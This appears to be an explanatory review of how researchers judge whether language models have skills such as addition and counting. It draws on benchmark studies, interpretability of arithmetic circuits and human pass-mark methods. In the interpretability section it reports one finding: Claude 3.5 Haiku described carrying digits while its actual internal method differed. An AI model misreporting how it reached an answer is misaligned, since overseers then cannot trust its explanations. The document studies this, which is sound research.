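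In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" in a related set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. The score of GPT-5.2, a newer model, fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. Some of its success therefore depended on the digits, although their values were supposed to be arbitrary. It still solved most of the puzzles, so digit-based shortcuts could explain only a minority of its right answers. Symbols may also be harder for a model to process than digits, so a useful control would be to keep the digits but shuffle which colour each one stands for.

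Counting right answers can also understate what a model has grasped. When o3 saw the puzzles as images and could use Python, it produced correct grids for only 29.2% of them but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It had worked out some rules that it could not carry out. Checking only the grids would miss this, as well as the unintended rules in the text version. The three main models in the study date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

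### A network limited to the range it was trained on

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". They called this property of thought systematicity and argued that there is no reason to expect it in neural networks. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni argued that they had met this challenge. They trained a small network on many invented languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them. If "dax" means a red disc, "dax blicket" might mean three red discs. The network then had to use a few examples of a new language to interpret combinations it had not seen.

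In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested the same network with different numbers of repetitions. It could learn a word meaning "repeat two times", or any number up to eight, though less reliably as the number rose, but it could not learn "repeat nine times". Its training had included only operations that produced two to eight discs.

The network also failed when the word meant "repeat once", which requires only giving back the same disc. This suggests that limited memory does not explain its failure at nine. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new versions of the network. One that had seen shorter and longer operations, but none of length four, could not reliably learn to repeat something four times. The original network failed to copy sequences outside its usual range even though its input contained the complete answer.

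The network's accuracy also depended on the colour, although the rules of these languages give no colour a special role. On one type of phrase, the network got 62% right when green was the colour it had to use in a new combination, but only 16% when it was yellow.

These tests are strong evidence against a general repetition rule in this small, specialised network, but they don't show how a current language model would perform. No people took the new tests, although Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people who had seen three and five repetitions would have no trouble with four.

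### Counting identical items

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models rows of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and asked how many there were. They lengthened the rows until each model gave more wrong answers than right ones, and called that length the model's counting capacity. The median was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4, now an old model. Among 2026 models, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352, Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96. Their developers have since released newer versions.

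Counting follows the same rule whatever the items are, but changing the items or the marks between them greatly changed how far models could count. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Dai and Fan repeated the test in 11 formats with 16 models. Differences between models explained about 77% of the variation in counting capacity, measured on a logarithmic scale, and differences between formats explained about 6%. The ranking of the models was therefore fairly stable, but testing a model in a single format could greatly overstate or understate how far it could count.

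In one test, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors beyond its limit were exactly 100 too low. A model that was only estimating the length of the row would be unlikely to make that error so often. The pattern looks more like a slip in a real counting procedure, just as answering 28 to 19 + 19 looks like a forgotten carry.

Dai and Fan compared 77 of the models that can reason in writing before they answer, with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning typically used more than 200 times as many tokens. They suggest that a written running total helps little when the items are identical, because nothing shows which item the model had reached. A person could solve this by ticking off the items.

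Two of the models were also tested on copying the row, and both began to make errors after a few hundred items. Part of the difficulty in counting is therefore keeping track of position rather than adding one each time. But the models could copy longer rows than they could count, so keeping track of position does not explain the whole limit on counting.

Dai and Fan switched off tools for all the counting tests. With tools, a model could write a one-line program that counts items perfectly. But if it first had to copy the row into the program, copying errors would limit the accuracy of the count. A program that read the row from a file would avoid this, but a perfect score would then reflect the skill of the model and program together.

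### The newest models on impossible problems

Some of the most recent models have taken a test that changes problems to make them impossible. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems about loaded steel beams and spinning disks. In some problems, the load or speed was slightly below the point at which the beam would collapse or the disk would burst. In others it was above that point, so at least one of the requested quantities did not exist and the right response was to say so. The rival procedure is to apply the usual formulas anyway and report the problem as solved.

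Without a Python tool, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible problems and GPT-6-Astra rejected 69, even though some of the impossible loads and speeds were only 0.01% over the limit. None of the three rejected any of the 70 solvable problems. Gemini 4 Argon, another new model, did worse, rejecting 3 of 20 impossible beams in the main set and returning no answer for 15.

The slightly older Claude Opus 5 rejected only 1 of those 20 beams. Yet it solved all 20 solvable ones and calculated every limit accurately in ten separate questions about the limits of beams and disks. Yang and Wang then wrote new problems and asked only whether each design was feasible. Opus 5 rejected every impossible design, including ones it accepted when asked for a full set of answers. It could calculate the limit and judge whether a design exceeded it, but it often failed to act on that judgement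 when it had other quantities to report.

Yang and Wang also checked their own test for shortcuts. If impossible problems usually had larger loads, a model could pass by rejecting large numbers. They measured how well the stated load or speed predicted which problems were impossible, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.48 to 0.57, close to chance. For the problems in their earlier study, the scores were 0.94 to 1.00, so a model could have passed while doing almost no mechanics.

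### Whether a lower score means the skill is missing

People also make mistakes when they add very long numbers, and nobody concludes that they cannot add. A decline in accuracy with length may therefore be a limit of performance. One way to investigate is to measure how fast accuracy falls. If a model has a 99.5% chance of getting each digit right, and its errors are independent, it should get about 95% of ten-digit answers and 61% of hundred-digit answers entirely right.

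*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of prediction with the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and other 2025 models on addition and two other repetitive tasks, without tools. In every model and task tested, accuracy stayed high up to a certain length and then fell faster than it would if errors were independent. This rules out a constant rate of careless slips but not a limit of performance, because people also make more mistakes as they tire.

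A better test reduces the burden but keeps the rule the same. Hou and colleagues split one of the other tasks, multiplying strings of symbols from quantum physics, into two or three pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro then did roughly as well as its accuracy on short strings predicted, which suggests that it knew the rule but became unreliable over long answers. They did not try this with addition. In a test by Barman and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B got 27.5% of short calculations right when it had to give just the final answer, and 97.2% when it wrote out the intermediate results. A tester who saw only the first score would have failed a model that could do the calculations.

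Another objection is that a right answer reached by a different valid method is still right. Somebody who adds from left to right and corrects the earlier digits can add as well as somebody who starts from the right. If two methods give the same answer to every possible query, no change to the queries can distinguish them, and a claim about addition doesn't require distinguishing them. Qwen3-32B's 90% on five-digit sums is therefore evidence that it can add numbers of that length, while its 24 correct series of steps are evidence about a different skill, carrying out a rule it has been given. Beger and colleagues likewise do not call an unintended rule incorrect if it fits the examples. A tester should count such a rule against attributing the skill to a model only after finding a case within the claimed range where the rule gives the wrong answer.

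The altered question may also be harder than the original. For instance, a model that adds symbols in place of digits must also remember ten new meanings. A tester can check the parts separately by asking the model to translate the symbols into digits, and then to add the same numbers in ordinary notation. If it fails at translation, its low score on the combined task is little evidence about whether it can add. If it does both parts well, the tester can ask it to write out the translation before adding. If it then succeeds, it can add but needs help organising the work. If it still fails, its problem is combining the two steps, and the tester has reason to doubt that it can add in unfamiliar notation, but not that it can add ordinary numbers.

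## Evidence from controlled training and from inside the model

Outsiders can rarely search a language model's training data, so some researchers train their own small network on examples that follow a rule they chose. Because they have every training example and can check any output against the rule, they can classify each output as copied from the training data, new and valid, or invalid.

### The order in which networks learn examples and rules

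In *Grokking*, an early experiment of this kind, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on arithmetic with 97 numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that 90 + 10 gives 3. For division, they trained a network on half of all possible problems and tested it on the other half. The network got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps. On the test problems it showed almost no progress until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only at around step 1,000,000. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking". A tester at step 10,000 would have been right that the network was reproducing stored answers, but wrong to conclude that the same examples could never teach it the rule.

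Such a long delay is not typical. Power and colleagues chose training settings that emphasised it, and with more training examples the two scores rose closer together in time. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay on image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks.

A network can also learn the rule first and begin copying later. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in small steps, on black-and-white images of 36 cells. They divided each image into groups of cells, and every group had to contain an even number of black cells. With groups of three, about 17 million images satisfy this rule, and the training set contained 4,096 of them. A model that followed the rule without copying would match a training image about once in every 4,000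 images it generated.

Wang and colleagues recorded the first step at which more than 90% of a model's images followed the rule, and the first at which more than 10% were exact copies of training images. Learning the rule took about 1,000 steps with groups of two, 10,000 with groups of three and 100,000 with groups of four. Copying began after roughly 35 × N^1.14 steps, where N is the number of training images, and this hardly depended on the rule. For 4,096 images, that is about 460,000 steps. With groups of three, the model therefore spent a long period producing images that were almost all valid and almost all new.

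Harder rules and smaller training sets shortened this period or removed it. Models learned the rule for groups of six from 4,096 images but not from 2,048, because with the smaller set they began copying before they could learn it. With groups of nine or more, no model learned the rule within a million steps, and the valid images they produced by the end came from copying. A rising share of valid outputs is therefore not enough to show that a model is learning a rule. Researchers also have to check how many of those outputs are new.

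These timings are a poor guide to large language models. By step 460,000, the model had processed each training image nearly 29,000 times, far more often than a language model processes most of its training text. Wang and colleagues also used the same images to train small networks of the kind used for language. These networks also learned the rule before they began copying, but the period between the two was shorter.

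### Correcting for matches that occur by chance

An output can match a training example even if the model did not copy it. Wang and colleagues reported that, for groups of up to 12 cells, most of the valid groups in the models' images had appeared in training, and concluded that the models were recombining memorised groups. But only 2,048 patterns are valid for a group of 12, and 4,096 training images contain 12,288 such groups, so nearly every valid pattern would have been in the training set. A model that followed the rule perfectly would have produced the same overlap.

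Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, give a formula that corrects for chance matches. Suppose a model copies a training example with probability c and otherwise picks a valid output at random. If the training set contains a fraction f of all valid outputs, the expected share of matches is c + (1 − c) × f. If N_c of the model's N_g valid outputs match training examples, solving for c gives:

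copied share = (N_c / N_g − f) / (1 − f)

For example, a researcher might train a model on a random quarter of all two-digit sums and then let it write sums of its own choosing. If 400 of its 1,000 correct sums were in the training data, the formula gives an estimated copying rate of (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 20%. On this estimate, the model copied 200 sums and produced the other 800 independently, and a quarter of those 800 matched the training data by chance.

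The formula counts all excess matches as copying, whatever their cause. If the training data contained mainly small numbers and the model was also biased toward small numbers, the estimate would be too high. The researcher also needs to know f, which is easy to calculate for two-digit sums but impossible for translations.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used the formula on strings of symbols built from nested rules, somewhat as sentences are built from phrases. Their training set held 20,000 of about 6.4 billion valid strings, so whole strings very rarely matched by chance. Short fragments matched by chance much more often, so the correction for chance mattered for them. The copied share of fragments rose before the researchers could detect any copying of whole strings.

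The models also copied strings made of common fragments sooner than strings made of rare ones, even though no string appeared twice in the training data. Removing duplicates from training data therefore does not prevent copying. Similarly, a model might reproduce a familiar line of working within a solution, and searching the training data for the whole solution would not reveal it.

### Measuring memory and rules in the same network

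When a task has one right answer, researchers can test for memorisation by attaching something to each example that no rule predicts. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to compare two five-letter strings of DNA and fill in a table of 36 scores. A fixed rule determines the whole table. After each table they added four random binary digits, which stayed the same throughout training. A network could learn the rule for the table, but it could only memorise the digits. The equivalent for addition would be to write a random letter after every sum and test whether the model remembered it.

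With small training sets, the networks learned the tables and the random digits at about the same speed and did badly on new tables, which suggests that they were memorising both. With larger sets, they learned the 36-entry tables before the four random digits, though the tables were much longer. Early in training, their accuracy on the training tables roughly equalled their accuracy on new tables plus their accuracy on the random digits. A network that got 30% of new tables and 20% of the random digits right, for instance, would get about 50% of the training tables right.

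This is evidence that a network can learn the rule and memorise examples together, but weaker evidence that the rule explains exactly 30% of the answers and memory 20%. Because memorising four digits is a different task from memorising a table, So and colleagues warn against such an exact division. The relation also breaks down once the network does well on new tables.

In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) studied a task in which most training examples have a plus or minus label that follows a rule, but a fraction have random labels. The random labels stand for isolated facts, such as the past tense "went". The learner must apply the rule to new examples and also recall the random labels, without being told which examples are which.

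The researchers calculated how well several simple learners would do when 10% of the labels were random. A linear learner, which adds up weighted inputs and reports the sign of the total, had no setting at which it did well at both recalling the random labels and applying the rule behind the other labels. Its weights can express only one rule of this kind, and even exactly the right rule would get half of the random labels wrong. Some learners with much more capacity could recall almost all the random labels and still apply the rule nearly as well as possible, though their error rate on new examples was about 20% because there were too few training examples to determine the rule more precisely.

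Evidence of memorisation therefore does not count against the claim that a model follows a rule. A model might recite "23 + 34 = 57" from a web page and still work out the sum of two ten-digit numbers by a general method. People likewise recall 6 + 9 but calculate 6,482 + 9,157. A threshold for addition should require success on new sums, but there is no reason to require that the model has memorised no sums.

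### Finding a mechanism and testing it

Researchers cannot retrain a large commercial model every time they want to know how it learned to add, but if they have its parameters, they can examine how the finished model produces an answer. A transformer processes text in a series of layers. Components called attention heads copy information from one token to another, and units called neurons transform the information at each token. The numbers these components produce for a given input are called activations.

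Researchers can begin with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read something from the model's activations, such as whether a column of a sum produces a carry. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses it. In patching, they save some of the model's activations from one problem and insert them while it works on another. If activations from "21 + 17 =" make the model answer 38 to "226 − 68 =", those activations carry information that affects the answer.

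Another intervention, ablation, replaces a component's activations with zero or with their average over many problems. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on that component. Researchers can also ablate everything else and see whether the component alone is enough. A convincing account passes both tests and predicts which answers will change.

### How networks add

Researchers have found the clearest mechanisms in small networks trained only on arithmetic. Power and colleagues had already noticed that some of their networks arranged the numbers in a circle. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer performs clock arithmetic. It represents each number as angles on circles, then combines the angles of two numbers to get the angles of their sum. Because a full turn returns to the starting point, the sums wrap around as they do on a clock. Dalton (2026), in *How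 Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, reports that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed, also in 2023, that different networks can solve this task with distinct algorithms. Even in networks this simple, identical answers therefore don't guarantee the same method.

A mechanism for one skill can also contribute to another. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a network to add six-digit numbers and worked out its algorithm. They then copied its parameters into a larger network and trained that network mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied parts for both operations. This reuse is more direct evidence that the two skills are related than a correlation between models' scores on them would be.

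Large language models learn addition from ordinary text, and their mechanisms are less tidy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four of these models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on problems in which every number, including the answer, fitted into a single token. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to answer most of these problems correctly. Many of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One, for example, was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and made answers in that range more likely.

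Several patterns together can give the answer, though no single one does. For 226 − 68, that neuron leaves 31 possible answers. A neuron that favoured answers ending in 8 would reduce these to 158, 168 and 178, and one that favoured answers below 165 would leave only 158, the right one. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and regard it as neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation of whole problems. They sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types by the patterns they responded to. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems with that pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems.

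Researchers at Anthropic found a more organised version of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes their method, which replaces parts of a model with components that are easier to interpret and traces how these affect one another. To add 36 and 59, the model used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used a stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model's explanation did not match its method, as with the written steps that Barman and colleagues examined.

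The researchers found the same last-digit component active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references, where the model had to predict a year from a journal's volume number. When they replaced the component for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9 in one reference, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model evidently had not stored a separate answer for each setting.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found an addition mechanism with similarly broad use in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model added 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converted 14 to February, rather than moving six places round a 12-month circle. When the researchers inserted activations from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted activations from the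 August question into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14.

Much of this work took place in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while keeping only those 28 in the layer left it at 86%. The neurons formed groups that tracked the sum on clocks of different sizes, with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 positions. For 18 + 4, the two-position clock shows that the answer is even, the ten-position clock shows that it ends in 2, and the larger clocks distinguish 22 from 12 and 32. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported the same kind of division, with some features giving the approximate size of the answer and others giving properties such as whether it is even.

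These findings make the "bag of heuristics" look less random. A neuron that responds to even sums looks like a crude rule of thumb on its own, but it may be one position on a two-position clock. The accounts do not fully agree. Nikankin and colleagues argue that such clock-like features are only part of what language models use. They studied four operations across many layers, while Feucht and colleagues concentrated on addition in one layer.

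### Whether partial heuristics amount to a skill

The case against crediting a collection of heuristics with the skill of addition is that it may not work beyond familiar numbers. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 contributes nothing to a sum in the billions, whereas column addition uses the same few steps for numbers of any length. In Nikankin and colleagues' study, the problems went no higher than 1,000 for Llama 3, and the model still made mistakes. When it did, the heuristics gave slightly weaker support to the right answer, though no fewer of them were involved. These errors look more like the result of an unreliable balance of tendencies than a slip in a procedure.

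A defender can reply that partial methods can combine to give an exact answer. Someone who knows the last digit of a sum and can estimate the sum to within less than 5 can always work out the answer, because only one number in that range has the right last digit. People who learn column addition also begin with a memorised table of one-digit sums, and nobody says this prevents them from adding. On the conditional analysis of ability, such a method counts if it succeeds reliably.

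Each argument is right for a different range of numbers. An estimate to within 5 need not be very precise for two-digit numbers, but it must be accurate to about one part in two billion for ten-digit numbers, so the method becomes much harder as the numbers get longer. A model can avoid this by working on short blocks of digits, but it must then carry between blocks. Feucht and colleagues saw a related limit when they inserted activations from questions about months into ordinary sums. This made the model more likely to answer both 14 and 114, which have the same position on every clock from 2 to 100. They suggest that the hundreds digit was missing because questions about months never need it.

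If a model with such a mechanism reliably adds two-digit numbers, it is therefore reasonable to say that it can add them. But the mechanism is not good evidence that the model can add numbers of any length. The false rule that He and Wu's machines learned, for example, gave the right answers on short sums but failed on long ones.

### Whether a threshold should mention mechanism

For most purposes, a threshold should not require a particular method. Zhong and colleagues found that networks can learn more than one good algorithm even for clock arithmetic, so a requirement based on the first one discovered would wrongly fail systems that use another. Examiners also certify human accountants without inspecting the brain processes behind their answers.

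Evidence about how a model produces its answers is more useful for deciding what to test. If a model estimates the size of a sum and looks up its last digit, its typical wrong answer should be off by exactly 10, such as 85 or 105 for 36 + 59. A tester could look for such errors, especially on larger numbers, where the estimate is most likely to fail.

Internal evidence can also show that a model has a skill despite answering wrongly. Llama 3.1 often failed on questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?" Feucht and colleagues took the model's activations from month questions it had answered wrongly and inserted them into ordinary sums. In 63% of cases, the model then gave the correct intermediate total, which is 30 for the question above. It could add but not convert the total to a month. These errors should count against the model if the tester wants a calendar assistant,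 but not if the tester wants to know whether it can add.

When a claim is about method, such as that a model carries out a procedure it was given, the threshold has to cover the mechanism. The tester needs evidence that the steps affect the answer.

### Gaps in the internal evidence

A probe may detect information that the model does not use to produce its answer. Dalton trained probes to detect carries inside Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, as it added two-, four- and six-digit numbers. The probes worked well, but changing the activations they identified did not change the carries correctly. Dalton then tried a more elaborate method on 64 pairs of problems in which reversing one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. This method produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for an early version of the model and 12.5% for the final version, while direct patching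 never produced it.

This does not show that the model ignores carries, because the method may have changed the wrong activations, or the model may spread the information over too many places. But the digits in a column largely determine its carry, so a probe may compute the carry from the digits even if the model never does. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence for a mechanism until someone changes the activations and gets the expected change in the model's answers. Feucht and colleagues did this when they used probes trained on ordinary sums to steer answers about months and weekdays, although they had to make the activations ten times stronger than usual.

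An account may also explain only part of what a model does. Nikankin and colleagues first identified components that accounted for 96% of the model's performance by their measure, but they calculated this only on problems the model had already answered correctly. They also chose the types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people can recognise, so they could have missed others. In Feucht and colleagues' study, most of the drop from 95% to 86% came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that some of the neurons involved were missing from the 28. Feucht and colleagues do not explain how the model turns 14 into February, and other models may not use the same mechanism.

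Nearly all of these accounts describe answers that a model gives immediately, but many current models write out their reasoning first. Part of how such a model adds is then in the text, and an account of the neurons alone would leave it out. Dalton took the reasoning that Olmo 3 wrote at three stages of training and gave it to the versions from all three stages. Every version answered more accurately with the final version's reasoning than with that of the earlier ones. Dalton also prevented the model from using particular statements in its reasoning. Blocking statements about carries affected the final version's later predictions more than the earliest version's.

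Outsiders cannot perform most of these tests on commercial models, because patching and ablation require access to the activations, and companies usually provide only the model's text. Anthropic's researchers could trace addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku because they worked for its developer. A customer or regulator who wants similar evidence about a closed model has to obtain special access or rely on the developer's findings.

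## Pass marks set by human judges

Professional examiners cannot observe competence directly, so they infer it from answers to a sample of questions, and someone has to decide how many correct answers are enough. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*, a 1996 guide for test makers, Cizek borrows the measurement theorist Michael Kane's distinction between a performance standard and a passing score. A performance standard is the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose, which corresponds to a minimum competence threshold. A passing score is a point on the scale of a particular test, which corresponds to a pass mark.

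To turn a standard of competence into a pass mark, examiners usually describe the least capable person who should pass, known as the minimally competent candidate. For new doctors, this may be someone who is only just safe to practise. A panel of experts then estimates how that person would do on the test.

### The Angoff method

William Angoff, an American specialist in testing, outlined the most widely used procedure in 1971. Suppose an employer wants a written addition test for trainee bookkeepers. A panel using a modern version of the method would take these steps:

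1. Agree on a description of the minimally competent candidate, such as someone who reliably adds three-digit numbers on paper but sometimes slips when several columns carry.
2. Estimate, for each question, the probability that such a candidate would answer correctly. Many judges find it easier to imagine 100 such candidates and estimate how many would get it right.
3. Compare and discuss the estimates, often with data on how real candidates did.
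4. Rate every question again.
5. Add up each judge's ratings and average the totals.

Suppose one judge rates five sums at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The ratings add up to 3.2, so if the rest of the panel agrees, the pass mark is 3.2 out of five, or 64%. Scores on the test are whole numbers, so Cizek advises rounding up, which makes the pass mark four. Chance matters a great deal on a test this short, and a candidate whose chances on each sum matched the judge's ratings would pass only about 39% of the time.

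The result depends heavily on the description in step 1. Burr, Zahra and colleagues found in *Angoff anchor statements* that published studies describe the candidate as minimally "acceptable", "competent", "proficient" or "qualified", terms that need not mean the same thing. Their own medical school had defined a minimally competent graduate as one who meets the standard by the smallest possible margin. This definition is circular, because the judges are supposed to be setting the standard.

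Burr and colleagues also argue that judges should decide what every candidate *should* be able to do, given how important the content is, rather than predict what a weak candidate *would* do. In the bookkeeping test, weak trainees may usually get the hardest sum wrong even though the employer needs sums like it done correctly. A judge might rate that sum at 0.4 when predicting performance but at 0.9 when setting a requirement. That change alone raises the pass mark from 64% to 74%.

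### Methods that use real candidates or ordered questions

Three other methods reduce the amount of guessing about an imaginary person's answers.

| Method | What the judges do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmark | Read the questions in order of difficulty and mark the point beyond which a minimally competent candidate would probably fail | The score expected of someone at that level of ability |
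| Borderline group | Pick out real candidates whose competence is doubtful | The median score of that group |
| Contrasting groups | Sort real candidates into competent and not competent | The score that best separates the groups |

A judge using the bookmark method makes one decision instead of one per question. However, the test makers need data on how hard each question is, and they have to choose what chance of a right answer the judge should look for, often two-thirds. The order of difficulty is also based on human candidates' results, and a question that people find easy may be hard for a language model.

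The two group methods rely on a more familiar kind of judgement, since teachers often have to say whether a pupil can add. But the borderline-group method may have few candidates to work with, and judges tend to put people they don't know well into the borderline group. The contrasting-groups method can also fail. In a 1980 review, *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, Shepard describes a mathematics test for 16- and 17-year-olds in New Jersey on which the two groups' scores overlapped so much that the calculated mark passed everybody. To use either method on AI systems, a tester needs an independent way of telling which systems can do the task. Records of past work might provide this for an established skill but not for a new one.

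### How far judges disagree

Cizek reproduces the ratings that 13 judges gave to ten questions. In the first round, the judges' ratings implied pass marks ranging from 57% to 82%. For the hardest question, one judge expected 30 of 100 minimally competent candidates to answer correctly and another expected 90. After a second round, the pass marks ranged from 63% to 79%. The panel's average rose only from 72.6% to 73.8%, and both figures round up to eight questions out of ten. Cizek warns that a narrower range is not necessarily an improvement, because one forceful judge may have dominated the discussion.

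The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of judges. Shepard cites a comparison of two methods on an examination for surgeons. In both, judges rate the questions much as they do in Angoff's method. One method failed 23% of the candidates and the other failed 46%.

Some researchers have tried using language models as judges. Kassab (2026), in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, compared ten faculty members at a medical school in Dubai with five models. All rated the same 120 questions from an examination that 73 students had taken. The faculty members' individual pass marks ranged from 59% to 81%, so a student who scored 70% would have passed under seven of the ten. The models' pass marks ranged only from 66% to 72%.

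The faculty panel's average was 69.1% and the model panel's was 68.9%. After Kassab lowered both by about 4.5 points to allow for measurement error, the same 52 students passed under either mark. Only 47 passed under a different method, which calculates the mark from the score of a student near the top of the class, so the choice of method affected more results than the choice between human and model judges.

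Kassab notes that the models may have agreed more closely with one another because of similar training, so their agreement does not show that they were better judges. Both panels saw the students' previous grades, which may have drawn their estimates together. The faculty members did not discuss individual questions, although many Angoff panels do. Kassab ran each model only once and names some versions inconsistently, which makes the result harder to check. The study's definition of a minimally competent student is circular because it refers to the cut-off the judges were meant to set.

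### Why a pass mark is a policy decision

In 1978 the statistician Gene Glass argued that every method of setting a pass mark is arbitrary or rests on arbitrary premises. James Popham replied that a pass mark can depend on judgement without being careless or capricious. Most specialists came to accept both points. Cizek describes standard setting as a rational procedure for making a judgement, and does not assume that a true dividing line exists.

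Shepard gives examples of pass marks that were openly set to meet practical needs. During a shortage of teachers in Georgia, officials set a pass mark meant to represent the least a teacher could know, then lowered it to be safe. Too few candidates passed to fill the vacancies, so they replaced it with a mark that would produce the number of teachers they wanted. The committee for a landscape architecture examination changed methods to get a higher pass rate. Willem Hofstee's compromise method makes such considerations explicit. Judges state the highest and lowest pass marks and failure rates they would accept, and a formula gives a mark in between.

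Even after a panel has settled the purpose of a test, it has reason to change the pass mark if there is evidence that the mark fails many doctors whose supervisors know them to be competent, or passes many who go on to harm patients. But evidence cannot settle how many competent doctors the panel should be willing to fail to keep out one dangerous one.

Shepard allows that a few very small skills, such as adding single digits, may be all-or-nothing. Even for these, a pass mark of 100% would be too strict, because competent adults sometimes make mistakes when balancing a chequebook.

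### Human examinations taken by AI systems

In 2023 Ethan Callanan and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 mock versions of the first two examinations for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification for investment professionals. The CFA Institute does not publish the pass marks for the real examinations, so the researchers estimated them. For the first examination, they required 70% overall and at least 60% in every topic. They concluded that ChatGPT would probably fail both examinations, while GPT-4 had a decent chance of passing both if the prompt included worked examples or told it to reason step by step.

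Two years later, *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) reported that most of the models it tested passed mock versions of all three levels, and that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on the first. No plausible disagreement among judges about the pass mark would change that result. It is less certain what a pass implies about a model's other skills.

An examination covers a small part of what a professional does. Examiners can accept this because people who know the tested material usually have many of the untested skills too. For example, an addition test for trainee bookkeepers does not need to check whether they can copy a figure from an invoice or notice a missing receipt. Candidates have often met other requirements as well. Shepard quotes examiners who believed most of their candidates were competent because they had completed accredited courses and supervised fieldwork, so the examination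 only had to add to that evidence.

A language model may not have the same combination of skills. It may have trained on many similar examination questions without having done anything like the fieldwork. Models that Dai and Fan tested could make errors when copying a row of a few hundred identical items, which people would not expect from a system that passes finance examinations. Mollick, in One Useful Thing, calls this kind of uneven ability "jagged". He judges that Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, although simple errors are no longer the main reason.

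The ratings of individual questions also reflect how hard the questions are for people. In the bookkeeping test, a model might get the four harder sums right and miss the easiest. It would pass with four out of five, but few trainees would produce that pattern, and the judges did not consider it when they set the mark.

Human examinations are still useful because experts with no stake in the model set the standard, and the public has some idea of what it means. People's abilities are uneven too. Burr and colleagues point out that borderline medical students tend to do well on some tasks and badly on others, and medical schools still have to decide whether they pass. Testers can also check the skills that examiners take for granted, for instance by adding a copying test to the addition test.

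Popham and other defenders of pass marks in general have argued that a flawed standard is better than none if someone has to make the decision anyway. This argument is persuasive when the alternative is relying on a developer's description of its own model, but much weaker when an employer uses the exam result as a reason not to try the model on the actual work. The CFA scores are strong evidence that models can answer finance questions of that kind, but weaker evidence that they can do an analyst's job.

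### Whether strengths can offset weaknesses

Under a compensatory rule, strong performance in one area can make up for weak performance in another. An Angoff pass mark is compensatory because only the total score matters. A non-compensatory rule requires a candidate to meet each requirement separately. Callanan and colleagues used both kinds of rule, so to pass, a model needed a good average and no very low score in any topic. Burr and colleagues suggest that examiners might require a minimum on every question, or only on "red flag" questions about rare but critically important things.

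Letting high scores on some questions offset low scores on others makes sense when the questions are samples of one skill. A trainee who gets nineteen of twenty similar sums right can probably add. Offsetting makes less sense when the parts of a task depend on one another. If a payroll program sends money to the wrong accounts, its correct sums are of little use.

The drawback of a non-compensatory rule is that small error rates accumulate over many requirements, and some of the requirements a system misses may be trivial. Regulators applying EU law may face a similar choice if they have to combine scores from several domains.

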